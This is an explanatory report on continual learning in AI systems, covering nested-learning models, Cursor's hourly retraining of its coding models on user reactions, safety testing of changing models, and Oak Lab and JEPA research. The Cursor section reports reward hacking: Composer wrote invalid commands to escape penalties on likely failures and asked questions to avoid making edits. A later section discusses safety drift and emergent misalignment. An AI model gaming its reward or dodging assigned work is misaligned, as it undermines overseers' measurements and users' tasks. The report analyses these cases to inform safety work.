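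The paper describes catastrophic forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room, and does not claim to have solved it. Liu told Transformer that such designs are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". The paper's lead author, Ali Behrouz, said he doubted that his results were enough for full continual learning.

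### Sleep, and the missing replication

The main follow-up, by the same lead author, is *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026). It says that Hope only postpones forgetting, because new knowledge still has to fit into the same number of weights. It proposes a period of "sleep", in which the model stops taking in new text. Before a block updates, the program adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block and trains only those, so that the model can still reproduce what it knew before the update. The faster block then updates. With the blocks from the example, the 100-token block would pass on its knowledge ten times for each update of the 1,000-token block.

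In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice material using a method based on SEAL. Adding the transfer between blocks improved on plain Hope in the text-sorting tests with the same two sizes of Llama model. The method gives the model more room for new knowledge, but the paper suggests building the extra weights in from the start and unlocking them gradually, so a model that learned for long enough would eventually run out of them.

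Independent evidence on Hope is limited. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and unspecified design choices made even the earlier Titans results difficult to reproduce. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applies Hope's self-modifying memory to images but leaves out the blocks that learn at different speeds. Unrestricted updates made its network unstable, so it needed a limit on their size. This suggests that self-modification is not necessarily stable outside language.

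Hope is also unproven at large scale. The roboticist Chris Paxton contrasted its 1.3 billion weights with an estimated trillion in Gemini 3 Pro and called Hope far from useful on anything beyond toy tasks. The Llama experiments weaken this criticism somewhat, but they used only 8 billion weights. Hope does not yet qualify as the next step because it has not been tested against a frontier model that keeps good notes.

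### Surprise is not importance

Hope's slower blocks learn from errors in predicting the next token. Any text supplies this feedback, so Hope does not need an automatic scorer or solved examples, a requirement that limits most of the other methods. But prediction error measures how unexpected a passage is, not how useful it will be. A random serial number causes large errors even if nobody will need it again. An important sentence, such as one that moves a deadline by a week, may cause only small errors because its words are ordinary. The blocks also learn a false statement as readily as a true one.

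Mistakes could also be difficult to find. Liu says that a system with several parts learning at once becomes hard to control, and that when something goes wrong, nobody knows which part caused it. Unlike a faulty note or adapter, false information learned by Hope may have spread through several blocks by the time anyone notices.

### A separate network for every user

Companies serve language models with chips and software that work best when weights are fixed. They often store the weights at low precision to save memory, and a small update can be lost to rounding. Computing gradients also takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as reading the text. Behrouz and colleagues reply that only a few blocks change at a time and that the chip can process all the tokens between two updates in parallel. Both properties help, but the update rule still requires an error term for every token, so updating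 less often does not remove most of the gradient computation.

Storing separate weights for each user is a larger problem. Suppose 5 billion of a model's weights are in blocks that change, and each weight takes two bytes. One user's version of those blocks takes 10 GB, so a million users need 10 million GB. Moving the weights may be an even bigger problem. To write one token for each of 50 people, a chip has to fetch 500 GB of personal blocks from memory, instead of 10 GB of shared ones. An ordinary adapter takes far less space, about as much as a short phone video.

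Some companies might pay for this if personal weights worked much better than notes. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) tested a system that turns each day's conversations into training data and fine-tunes the model overnight. After three cycles, the model retained 80.4% of the knowledge, compared with 36.8% for a system that repeatedly summarised its context. But repeated summaries are a weak form of note-taking, and a system that saved and searched the original conversations might do much better.

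A system can also learn at several speeds without changing the model's shared weights. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) describes Memini, a memory kept outside the model, as ordinary notes are. Its contents strengthen or fade at different rates. So far it has had only an initial check on a stream of Wikipedia documents, in which the slow part proved necessary.

As a compromise, Hope could give each user a small self-modifying memory and have everyone share the slow blocks. This would greatly reduce the cost, but the slow blocks are meant to make learning last. If they stayed fixed, Hope would not retain any user's experience for long. If they learned from everyone, one person's private information could appear in answers to others.

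## Cursor's retraining of deployed models on user reactions

While Hope remains an experiment, Cursor, which makes a widely used AI code editor, already updates the weights of models that programmers use every day. It records how programmers react to a model's work, turns those reactions into rewards, and releases a retrained version within hours. Everyone shares the same model, so Cursor doesn't need separate weights for each user. Cursor's own figures show modest gains. Such fast updates also complicate safety testing, because the tested version may be replaced the same day.

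### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. After each keystroke or cursor movement, it can show a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes no model could predict what the programmer will do next. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, reportedly filtered its suggestions with a small separate model that had 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the programmer accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor chose instead to train Tab itself to show nothing when the programmer probably wouldn't want a suggestion.

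Jain illustrates the reward with simple numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, then

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The designers can move this threshold to any value t by setting the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on a suggestion's length and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

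### From a reaction to a new version

Nobody tells the model what p is. It chooses with some randomness among possible suggestions, including none, and the system records the state of the code, s, the choice, a, and the resulting reward, R. Training then moves the weights θ in the direction

average of R · ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

Here π is the probability that the model makes choice a in state s, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. R is 0.75 after an acceptance, which makes the suggestion more probable, and −0.25 after a rejection, which makes it less probable. Showing nothing contributes zero to the average, but it becomes more probable whenever rejections make suggestions less probable, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

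The formula works only if the recorded choices come from the version being trained. Suppose Tab keeps suggesting an outdated function, users reject it, and one update fixes this. Training again on the old records would penalize a mistake the model no longer makes, and those records contain nothing about what it now suggests instead. Cursor therefore has to release each new version and collect fresh reactions before the next update. In September 2025 this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 cycles a day.

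### Fewer interruptions

The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Both figures are Cursor's own measurements, and Jain gives no starting rates or margins of error.

Together, these figures suggest that the gain came from making fewer suggestions that users would reject. If the number of requests stayed the same and the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Suppose the old acceptance rate was 30%. Out of 100 suggestions, users would have accepted 30 and rejected 70. The new model would make 79, of which they would accept about 30 and reject 49. Seeing far fewer unwanted suggestions is useful to programmers, but these figures don't show that Tab became better at writing code.

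### A new Composer every five hours

In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits whole projects. Developers mostly train such agents in simulated projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is easy to simulate but the person directing the agent is not. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate that person.

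Each cycle starts with billions of tokens of interaction between users and the current version. Cursor's software converts these into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights, whereas many of the methods described earlier train only an adapter. Cursor then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if the results show no significant decline. The process takes about five hours.

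Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which serve different versions to different users over the same period. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. A/B tests are better evidence than comparing one month with the next, because the users or their projects may have changed between months. But these are again the company's own numbers, without sample sizes, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how many cycles produced them.

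Outsiders cannot easily check the method because they don't have Cursor's users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open attempt to reproduce Cursor's training for code completion. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, but here each request yields only one response and one reaction, so the project used a simpler method. It also had too few real users, so it used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score the completions from 0 to 10. This setup can test the training code, but it relies on a simulated user, which Cursor wanted to avoid.

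### How Composer avoided bad scores

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's training on real users.

Composer uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid command. Composer learned to write invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a genuine attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success averages −0.6, while an invalid command brings no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

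In the second case, Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Some questions are useful, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and Composer made edits much less often. Cursor's engineers changed the reward after monitoring showed the decline. Tab's reward of zero for doing nothing is deliberate, because making no suggestion is often the right choice, but a similar zero let Composer avoid work it was supposed to finish.

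Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people who need working code will complain, and each complaint helps engineers repair the reward. This is a fair point about failures that users notice, such as an agent that stops editing, but it is much weaker for failures that users accept or overlook. A programmer may accept a flawed suggestion because fixing it later seems easier than typing the line from scratch, or because a security hole is not visible. An edit can also stay in the code for months because nobody has read it.

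### Slow reactions and private code

Most of Composer's sessions are short, and the user reacts within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, so users will respond every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer because the user will judge a finished result rather than a single edit.

The feedback will also arrive late. If a reaction takes a day and Cursor releases a version every five hours, Cursor will have released four newer versions by the time the reaction arrives. It would have to release versions less often or learn from outdated records, which Jackson and colleagues say make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. The most informative feedback takes even longer. A colleague may reject the change in review, or the change may cause a failure two months later, when Cursor could have released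 nearly 290 more versions.

Privacy is another obstacle, as it would be for a shared version of Hope, because the reactions are of little use without the code they refer to. Cursor's $40 team plan included a team-wide privacy mode in September 2026, according to ChangeRadar's *Cursor*. If large companies keep their code out of training, the model will learn mostly from individuals and small teams, whose habits may differ.

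Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could keep a company's code within its own model. But Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that they need large batches of data to see progress. Probably only the largest customers could supply enough.

### One model, many users

Cursor uses some of the deployment data that Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI companies waste. Its models learn what holds across many programmers, such as which kinds of suggestion people reject, rather than the details of one workplace that an employee learns in the first six months. A programmer who triggers 2,000 Tab requests a day supplies 1/200,000 of that model's data. If she spends a week explaining her company's naming rules to Composer, the next version will hardly reflect them. She would do better to write the rules in a file that the agent reads at the start of each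 job.

Cursor is also unusually well suited to retraining on user reactions, because thousands of people do similar work in one program and most react within seconds or minutes. If a model gave tax advice, it might take a year for evidence of a mistake, such as a client paying a penalty, to become available for training.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied the training infrastructure, argue that a model's weights have finite capacity, and that using all of it for software engineering makes the model better at that job and cheaper to run. Cursor can therefore tolerate some forgetting in other areas. Few customers will mind if an update makes Composer worse at writing poetry, but that would be a bigger problem for the maker of a general assistant.

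This is good commercial evidence that a company can repeatedly update a model's weights from use and still have a working product. It falls short of the test for a next step, because the reported gains for Composer are a few percent on most measures and ordinary training might also have produced them. Cursor also trains its models on synthetic tasks, and it used 25 times as many for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, as for Composer 2. Some of these tasks require the agent to restore a feature deleted from a real codebase.

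### What survives a change of model

Weight updates last only as long as the model they belong to. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says Composer 2.5 used the same base. News emerged in November 2026 that Cursor had told two committees of the US House of Representatives it would explore moving away from Chinese models. Under30CEO's *Chinese AI Models Face a Rethink as Cursor Weighs an Exit* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, adds that Cursor had named no replacement.

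Much of what lasts in this kind of continual learning may be what the engineers learned. If Cursor switched models, it would lose the adjustments learned from users but keep the corrected reward rules, the tests and the software that runs the retraining cycle. It might also keep old sessions, but those would record the old model's behaviour.

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, as Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported. The two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together, and Cursor described it as its first model for more than software engineering, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Cursor (2026) expects SpaceX's chips to help it build stronger models that cost less to run. The editor was renamed Grok Build on November 30, according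 to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), and Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) adds that the companies have combined their product and model teams.

It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle has continued under SpaceX. If Cursor applies it to Grok, a broader model, programmers' reactions could affect Grok's answers on subjects other than programming.

### Safety results that go out of date

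Developers usually test a model before release and publish the results in a model card or system card. The AI researcher Stephanie Chan (2026) argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that those results may no longer hold once the model starts to change. The tests also cost too much to repeat continually, as does the reinforcement learning that developers use to make a model behave well. At one version every five hours, Cursor would release 33 more versions during a week-long safety test. Cursor automatically checks Composer for significant regressions, but Jackson and colleagues don't mention any safety tests among those checks.

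Chan thinks how serious this is depends on how many models there are, how often they change and how much they change. Cursor is a fairly easy case because it has a shared model and updates it a few times a day. In one of Chan's harder scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model and updates it every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day.

Small updates can add up. Suppose each one makes Composer 0.1 percentage points less likely to refuse a request for malicious code. A check against the previous version would probably miss such a small difference, but after 100 updates, or about three weeks, the refusal rate would have fallen by 10 points. A developer can catch this drift by also comparing each new version with a fixed one that has passed a full set of safety tests.

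There is evidence that training can change behaviour nobody meant to change. Chan cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training. She also describes how Jack Morris trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a small collection of web text, after which it went back to behaving like a base model, one that has had only pretraining.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, adds two stranger cases. Rewards for a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model more inclined to mention goblins. Training on specific kinds of bad behaviour has also produced "emergent misalignment", in which the model behaves badly in unrelated situations too. In the best-known experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws. This is a worry for Cursor because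 users sometimes accept insecure code, although Betley's team trained only on insecure code and Cursor's users presumably accept a mixture that is mostly sound.

All these cases come from separate, deliberate training runs, so they show what weight updates can do but not how often those effects occur across a stream of small updates. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude a developer's ordinary new releases because these lack the continuous and autonomous adaptation that concerns them. Cursor's cycle is hard to classify on this basis because its engineers built the process and can stop it, but users' behaviour determines what each new version learns.

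### Testing where a model is heading

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system may change after release, as well as its state at release. Evaluators would put it through long stretches of simulated use, some ordinary and some hostile, while it continued to learn. They would periodically pause the learning to measure the system's abilities and tendencies. Evaluators could then use the records to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed system will change and flags problems before they occur.

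For Cursor, this would mean running the whole training cycle on simulated programmers. That would reintroduce the modelling error that real-time training was supposed to avoid, but a simulation too crude to teach good programming may still be good enough for finding a dangerous tendency.

Frequent tests can also lose their value. Chan warns that a model may adapt to an evaluation it is repeatedly tested on, especially if the results feed back into training. This can happen even if CursorBench supplies no reward, because if Cursor keeps only the versions that pass, it selects for success on that particular test. A private set of questions, used rarely, would be more reliable.

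Chan suggests checks that remain usable while a model changes. Classifiers can screen its outputs during use, and those that read the network's internal activity need less compute than those built from language models and perform about as well. Another approach tests for consistency when the correct answer may change. Traffic laws in 2030 may differ from those of 2025, but a self-driving car should obey them the same way by day and by night. Similarly, one could check that a coding agent refuses to write malware whether it is asked for Python or Rust. Chan notes that nobody had yet applied these methods to continual learning, and doubts that they would be enough.

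A different approach is to make important behaviour harder to change. Chan borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, in which experience easily revises beliefs at the edge but hardly changes logic and basic values near the centre. She asks whether methods that protect old knowledge, such as replay, could also protect a model's values. Somebody would still have to decide which values to protect. Her 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, covers tests of a related idea, that a model can confine an update to the relevant weights if it can tell from context what task it is doing.

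Simulated use is a limited guide because two nearly identical systems may come to behave very differently after slightly different experiences. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that one such pair proves this can happen, but no number of runs without a problem can rule it out. They therefore recommend mechanisms that pause learning or restore an earlier version when a system becomes unpredictable. Cursor is well placed to restore an earlier version because one replacement would reach every user, but doing so would not remove the faulty code that programmers had already accepted.

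## Learning from action instead of text at Oak Lab and AMI Labs

Cursor's retraining improves a language model, but two new companies want to replace language models as the foundation of AI. Oak Lab, which Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed founded in Toronto in July 2026, is working on agents that learn from their own actions for as long as they run. AMI Labs, the start-up of former Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, wants to build systems that learn how the world works from video and other observations, then use that knowledge to plan. Both programmes build on serious research, but neither company has shown a system with abilities nearly as broad as a language model's.

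### A world larger than the agent

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*, he and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, because they wanted to rethink deep learning entirely. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

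Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis. As Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it, the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. This can hold even if the world's rules never change. Suppose the rule is y = x² and a learner can represent only straight lines. The best line has a slope of 2 near x = 1 and a slope of 6 near x = 3, so the learner must change its line when it moves from one region to the other. A learner that could represent curves would be able to stop updating, but Sutton and Javed claim that no agent will ever be big enough to stop.

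They also conclude that synthetic data is "a big mistake", because the simulator that produces it is also smaller than the world. This goes too far as a general rule, since a simulator of Go is exact and synthetic puzzles helped the ARC winners a lot. The objection is stronger for Patel's examples of elections and new companies. The hypothesis also doesn't show that the updates must go into the weights, since a frozen language model can keep updating its notes.

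Sutton has also argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries. AlphaEvolve is a partial counterexample, because frozen language models helped it find new mathematics. But people had to write the program that scored its outputs, and Sutton wants agents to learn that kind of evaluation for themselves.

He and David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, made the wider case in the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that systems trained on human data will be limited by what people know, and that further progress would come from agents that learn over long streams of interaction, with rewards from the environment instead of human raters. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which is pursuing a similar approach through reinforcement learning. His best precedent is AlphaZero, which learned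 Go by playing against itself and surpassed the versions of AlphaGo that had started from human games, though few activities outside games have a perfect simulator and a clear winner.

### How OaK would build its own skills

Oak Lab is named after OaK, a design Sutton presented in talks before the company existed. OaK stands for Options and Knowledge (钟, 2026, *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*). An option is a skill made up of a way of acting and a rule for when to stop.

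A delivery robot in an office building, for example, first uses its network to construct features, which are signals that describe its situation. One feature might become active whenever a door is open. The robot then sets itself the subtask of activating that feature. It still counts its ordinary rewards along the way and adds a bonus for ending with the door open, so ramming the door is a poor solution if damage reduces reward. By trial and error, it learns an option that achieves the subtask, such as turning the handle, pushing, and stopping once the door is open. It then learns a model of the option that predicts how much reward the robot will gain or lose by following it and where the robot will end up.

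Finally, the robot plans by comparing options without carrying them out. In simplified form, the value of a situation s is

v(s) = max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) · v(s′) ]

where r(s, o) is the expected reward while the robot carries out option o, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that it ends in situation s′. Suppose opening the door costs 10 points in time. It works 90% of the time and leads to a situation worth 80, while a locked door leaves the robot in one worth 30. The option is worth −10 + 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 65. A detour costs 45 but always reaches the destination, which is worth 100, so its value is 55 and the robot chooses the door. If people start locking the door half the time, the model picks this up from experience. The door option then falls to 45, and the robot takes the detour without any engineer retraining it.

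The cycle repeats for as long as the agent runs. The system keeps features that prove useful for planning and replaces others, and new features can build on existing skills. The growing set of skills is rather like DreamCoder's growing library of functions, and it has a similar weakness, because an agent can invent any number of subtasks and must find out which are worth practising.

Oak Lab has not yet presented a complete OaK agent. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026). At two bytes each, a trillion weights fill 2,000 GB of memory. Holding them would take 25 NVIDIA H100 chips with 80 GB each, which together can draw about 17,500 watts. The goal therefore depends on new hardware as well as new algorithms.

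A more immediate problem is that OaK's first step requires a network that can keep producing new features indefinitely, and ordinary networks gradually lose that ability.

### Networks that stop learning

Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting because a network that has lost plasticity may still perform its old tasks well but be unable to learn a new one.

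In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) tested for this loss with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired up 1,000 categories to make a long series of small tasks. A network might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy would mean the network had become worse at learning.

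The networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, and some did worse. A linear network has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixels. Dohare and colleagues tried many network designs and settings, which changed when the decline began but rarely prevented it.

In another test, a network learned to recognise five categories, then ten, and so on up to 100, with the images from all earlier categories still available. At first, its earlier learning helped it do better than a new network trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and by the end it was 5% less accurate than the new network.

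The damage can also occur when the task stays the same. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that developers also use on language models. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps, then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt. Dohare and colleagues attribute this to both forgetting and loss of plasticity, because the robot lost a good way of walking and could not learn it again.

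Only the weights differ between a network's first task and its 2,000th, so the cause must lie in them. One cause is that some units stop learning. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Training can push the weights so far that the total is negative for every image. The unit then always outputs zero, and because a small change to its weights doesn't affect the network's answer, gradient descent stops adjusting them. In one series of 800 tasks, this happened to up to a quarter of the units. The weights also grew larger, which slows learning, and many units came to duplicate one another.

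Several standard techniques worsened the loss of plasticity, including Adam, the usual way of adjusting step sizes in reinforcement learning. It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models. Dohare and colleagues lacked the resources to test one, but they expect little trouble when a model goes through only a few rounds of fine-tuning. Larger networks also lost less plasticity in their tests, although even the largest lost some.

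### Resetting little-used units

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the usual way but occasionally gives a little-used unit a fresh start. The program keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes:

u_new = 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ |w_out|

Here u is the unit's utility, h is its current output, and the sum covers the sizes of its outgoing weights. A unit with a typical output of 2 and outgoing weights whose sizes add up to 3 has a utility near 6. A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights whose sizes add up to 0.5 has a utility near 0.05, so it is a much better candidate for replacement.

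The program gives the chosen unit random incoming weights, like those of a new network, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. Because the unit's utility is also zero, the program would immediately choose it again. The program therefore protects the unit for a set number of updates, which gives it time to become useful. Resets are rare. In the test with 100 categories, the program replaced roughly one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates.

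With this addition, networks kept their plasticity through 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Their final accuracy was only slightly higher than that of a network started afresh for each task, but earlier learning was helping again: on the 5,000th task they reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes instead of 125. Simpler methods that keep the weights small also worked on the ImageNet tasks, though less well. The walking robot needed one of these methods alongside continual backpropagation, because without it the results depended heavily on the settings. This is strong evidence that loss of plasticity can be avoided, at least in small networks.

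### Whether forgetting is "totally curable"

Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But Dohare and colleagues write that the algorithm "in its current form does not tackle the forgetting problem", because it measures each unit's usefulness only for current data.

The algorithm could even make forgetting worse because of how it calculates utility. A unit might be essential for recognising stop signs but silent while the network learns about cats and houses. Each update keeps 99% of the unit's old utility, so less than 1% remains after 500 silent updates. A single ImageNet task takes 3,000 updates, so by the end of it the unit's utility is close to zero and the algorithm may reset it.

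The experiments were not designed to detect this. The ImageNet tasks hardly ever repeat, so no one tested the network on stop signs again. In the test with 100 categories, the network kept training on images from all the old categories. This is an extensive form of replay, which Marek and colleagues also found effective against forgetting. Replay is the remedy with the best evidence, but Oak Lab has ruled it out because it wants algorithms that learn "without storing or replaying data".

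Dohare and colleagues suggest measuring each unit's utility over a longer period, to identify units that were useful in the past. Sutton may have this kind of idea in mind, and it could work, but the more units it protects, the fewer remain for new learning.

Others at Sutton's university treat forgetting as an open problem. 雷峰网's *强化学习大本营新作*, a September 2026 article in the Chinese technology press, describes a method called FAME from a University of Alberta team. FAME uses a statistical test to choose whether its fast learner starts each new task from the system's general knowledge, from the previous task or from scratch. A slower learner then merges the result into its long-term knowledge while minimising a measure of forgetting. FAME, which also uses a memory buffer, outperformed several established methods on Atari games and simulated robot arms. On this evidence, loss of plasticity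 looks fixable, but the claim about forgetting is still a prediction.

### Predicting states instead of pixels

LeCun agrees with Sutton that language models are a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), but he proposes a different alternative. He left Meta in late 2025, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports $1.03 billion in funding for AMI Labs. The company is building learned world models, which are networks that predict what will happen next, including after an action.

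One way to build such a model is to train it to predict every pixel of the next video frame. Much of the model's effort then goes into details that nobody could predict or needs to know, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns video into lists of numbers that describe the scene, and the system predicts those numbers instead of the pixels. If a ball rolls past the tree, the description should capture the ball's path and can leave out the leaves.

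Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the largest test of this idea on robots in which LeCun took part, carried out while he was at Meta. The program hides patches of a video and trains the network to reduce

L = ‖ P(E(x), m) − Ē(y) ‖₁

where x is the video with patches missing, m marks where they were, and y is the complete video. E is the encoder and P the predictor. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers, counted only for the hidden patches. There is an obvious way to cheat, which is to describe every video with the same numbers and predict them perfectly. To prevent this, the target comes from Ē, a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the encoder, and the training step treats it as fixed.

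The encoder has a billion weights and learned from more than a million hours of video. Those videos do not record motor commands, so they cannot directly teach a robot what its own movements will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and the arm's recorded positions. This predictor learned to predict the description of the next frame from a movement and the description of the current frame.

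### A robot arm that compares outcomes

To give the arm a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system encodes the photograph and the current camera image, then looks for movements that minimise

D = ‖ P(a₁, …, a_T ; z_now) − z_goal ‖₁

Here a₁ to a_T are the next T movements, and the two z's are the descriptions of the current image and the goal. In the reported comparison, the system planned one movement ahead. In each of ten rounds, it sampled 800 random movements and kept those with the smallest predicted distance from the goal, then drew the next round's samples from around them. The arm made the best movement, and the system took a new picture and planned again.

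The arms stood in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. Octo, one of the rival systems, imitates recorded demonstrations. Cosmos predicts video, and the researchers tested it only in the second laboratory. They ran ten trials per task in each laboratory. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
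|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 60 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 | 60 | Not tested |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 | 70 | Not tested |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 | 50 | 0 |

These are good results for a system that had never seen the rooms and received no reward or training for the tasks, but with so few trials, small differences mean little. The arm also did much better at picking up and placing the box than at only grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp. The details of each set-up therefore probably mattered a good deal. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan a movement and Cosmos took four minutes, which supports LeCun's argument that predicting pixels wastes effort.

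People still did some of the hardest work. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three photographs of the object (in the gripper, near its destination and in place) and fixed the number of steps for each stage. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. The encoder and predictor stayed frozen, so the system learned nothing lasting from its attempts. In that sense, V-JEPA 2 is another form of test-time search, using a model of the physical world instead of a model of text.

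Later work has extended the method. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes robots that plan from one photograph of the final result, without photographs of the intermediate steps. Even small versions sometimes succeeded on real robot arms, and success generally rose with model size and fell with task complexity. *JEPA Dots* (2026) compares a compact new design with systems built on V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2's encoder. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, the new design succeeded 84.9% of the time, while the V-JEPA 2.1 systems succeeded 68.8% of the time with a small encoder and 69.9% with a larger one. All three systems produced movements directly instead of searching for them, so the scores provide little evidence about planning, but they do suggest that a bigger encoder does not always help enough to justify the extra computation.

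### Observation, action and a controller

A robot that kept learning would need to combine what it sees with what it does. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) divide learning into three parts. System A learns from observation, as babies do when they get better at telling human faces apart. System B learns from action, as toddlers do when they learn to walk. System M is a controller that decides which of the two should learn, from what material and towards what goal.

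Each kind of learning has weaknesses that the other could reduce. Observation scales well, but an observer struggles to tell cause from correlation and cannot choose which data to collect next. Action reveals causes, but it usually takes very many attempts and a well-specified reward. System A could give System B a compact description of the world and a model for planning, and System B could look for events that System A predicts badly.

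People currently act as System M. In the V-JEPA 2 project, engineers chose the videos, decided when to switch from observation to robot training, and froze the encoder. In Agentic-TTT, a model does a small part of this job. Dupoux and colleagues want a controller that does all of it while the system operates. They consider current test-time methods "minor variations over an overall rigid system" compared with children, who learn a whole language after "deployment".

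Dupoux and colleagues offer a blueprint but no working system. They propose building one through a process modelled on evolution. An agent would learn throughout a simulated lifetime under a fixed controller, and an outer process would then adjust the controller and the agent's starting state based on how well that lifetime went. Each lifetime supplies only one data point, so they expect to need millions. If each took an hour of computing, a million lifetimes would take 1,000 machines about six weeks, and a lifetime in a rich simulation would take far longer than an hour. The plan also depends on simulators, which Sutton and Javed distrust. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learning systems of broad scope are "probably decades away".

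One of their proposed tests measures how many attempts a system needs to learn a new video game. GPT-6 Astra, which writes its own symbolic models of games, already does very well on a similar test. Their other example, which measures how many hours of exposure a system needs to learn a language as a child does, is still much harder for a system that learned from a large part of the internet.

### Slow experience, rare rewards and short plans

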